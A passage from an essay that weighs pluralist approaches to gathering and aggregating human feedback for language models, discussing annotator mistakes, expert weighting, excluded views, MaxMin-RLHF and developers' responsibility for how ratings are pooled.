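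It is also unclear which differences between people matter most. González Barman and colleagues name gender, ethnicity, age, class and nationality as natural candidates but do not choose among them. They describe InstructGPT's evaluators as almost half American, but the survey they reprint gives 17%. The evaluators were diverse in nationality but not in education.

### Replies to the pluralists

Pluralism can preserve mistakes along with reasonable differences. Buyl and colleagues examined two safety datasets, including Anthropic's comparisons, and found that annotators frequently used their discretion arbitrarily. Ghafouri and colleagues' work suggests that some ratings don't reflect a stable opinion at all. Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their approach before they start rating. This would help developers distinguish mistakes from reasonable differences, because they could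 check each expert's ratings against their stated approach. For example, a high mark for boundaries on an answer with no reminder that it came from an AI would probably be a mistake if Expert C gave it, but not if Expert A did.

A wider range of evaluators also doesn't help much with questions of fact. Adding people who believe that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases doesn't improve a panel's explanation of them. González Barman and colleagues acknowledge this tension between inclusion and accuracy, and suggest giving more weight to people with relevant expertise.

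Some views should also have no influence, even if they are sincere and stable. González Barman and colleagues would exclude racist and sexist values, and propose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for deciding what else to exclude, though they admit that its interpretation is controversial. A minimum standard like this matters most for methods like MaxMin-RLHF, which would otherwise prioritise whichever group is least satisfied, even if that group is dissatisfied because the model won't insult people. But it settles few ordinary disagreements, since answers can differ as much as the frank and gentle replies to the tired user and still respect human rights.

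A company that sells one product may need it to behave predictably. This is a good reason to have a clear policy, but pooling evaluators' ratings doesn't necessarily provide one. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings for boundaries produces a standard that none of them holds. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a crisis line could give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. They concede that this is harder for a general chatbot, which can't know whether the next user is curious about coping strategies or in danger. Conitzer and colleagues consider separate systems for different groups, but warn that these could divide people unnecessarily and that a national government may need one system for all its citizens.

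Developers remain responsible for the outcome however they collect and combine verdicts. They choose the groups, the voting rule and the views to exclude. Jafari and colleagues point out that averaging is also such a choice, because it determines which errors a system will make and who will suffer from them. Coyne observes that the losers of a majority vote have more reason to accept the result if they have other chances to win. But developers who pool their comparisons cannot find out whether the same people lose every time.
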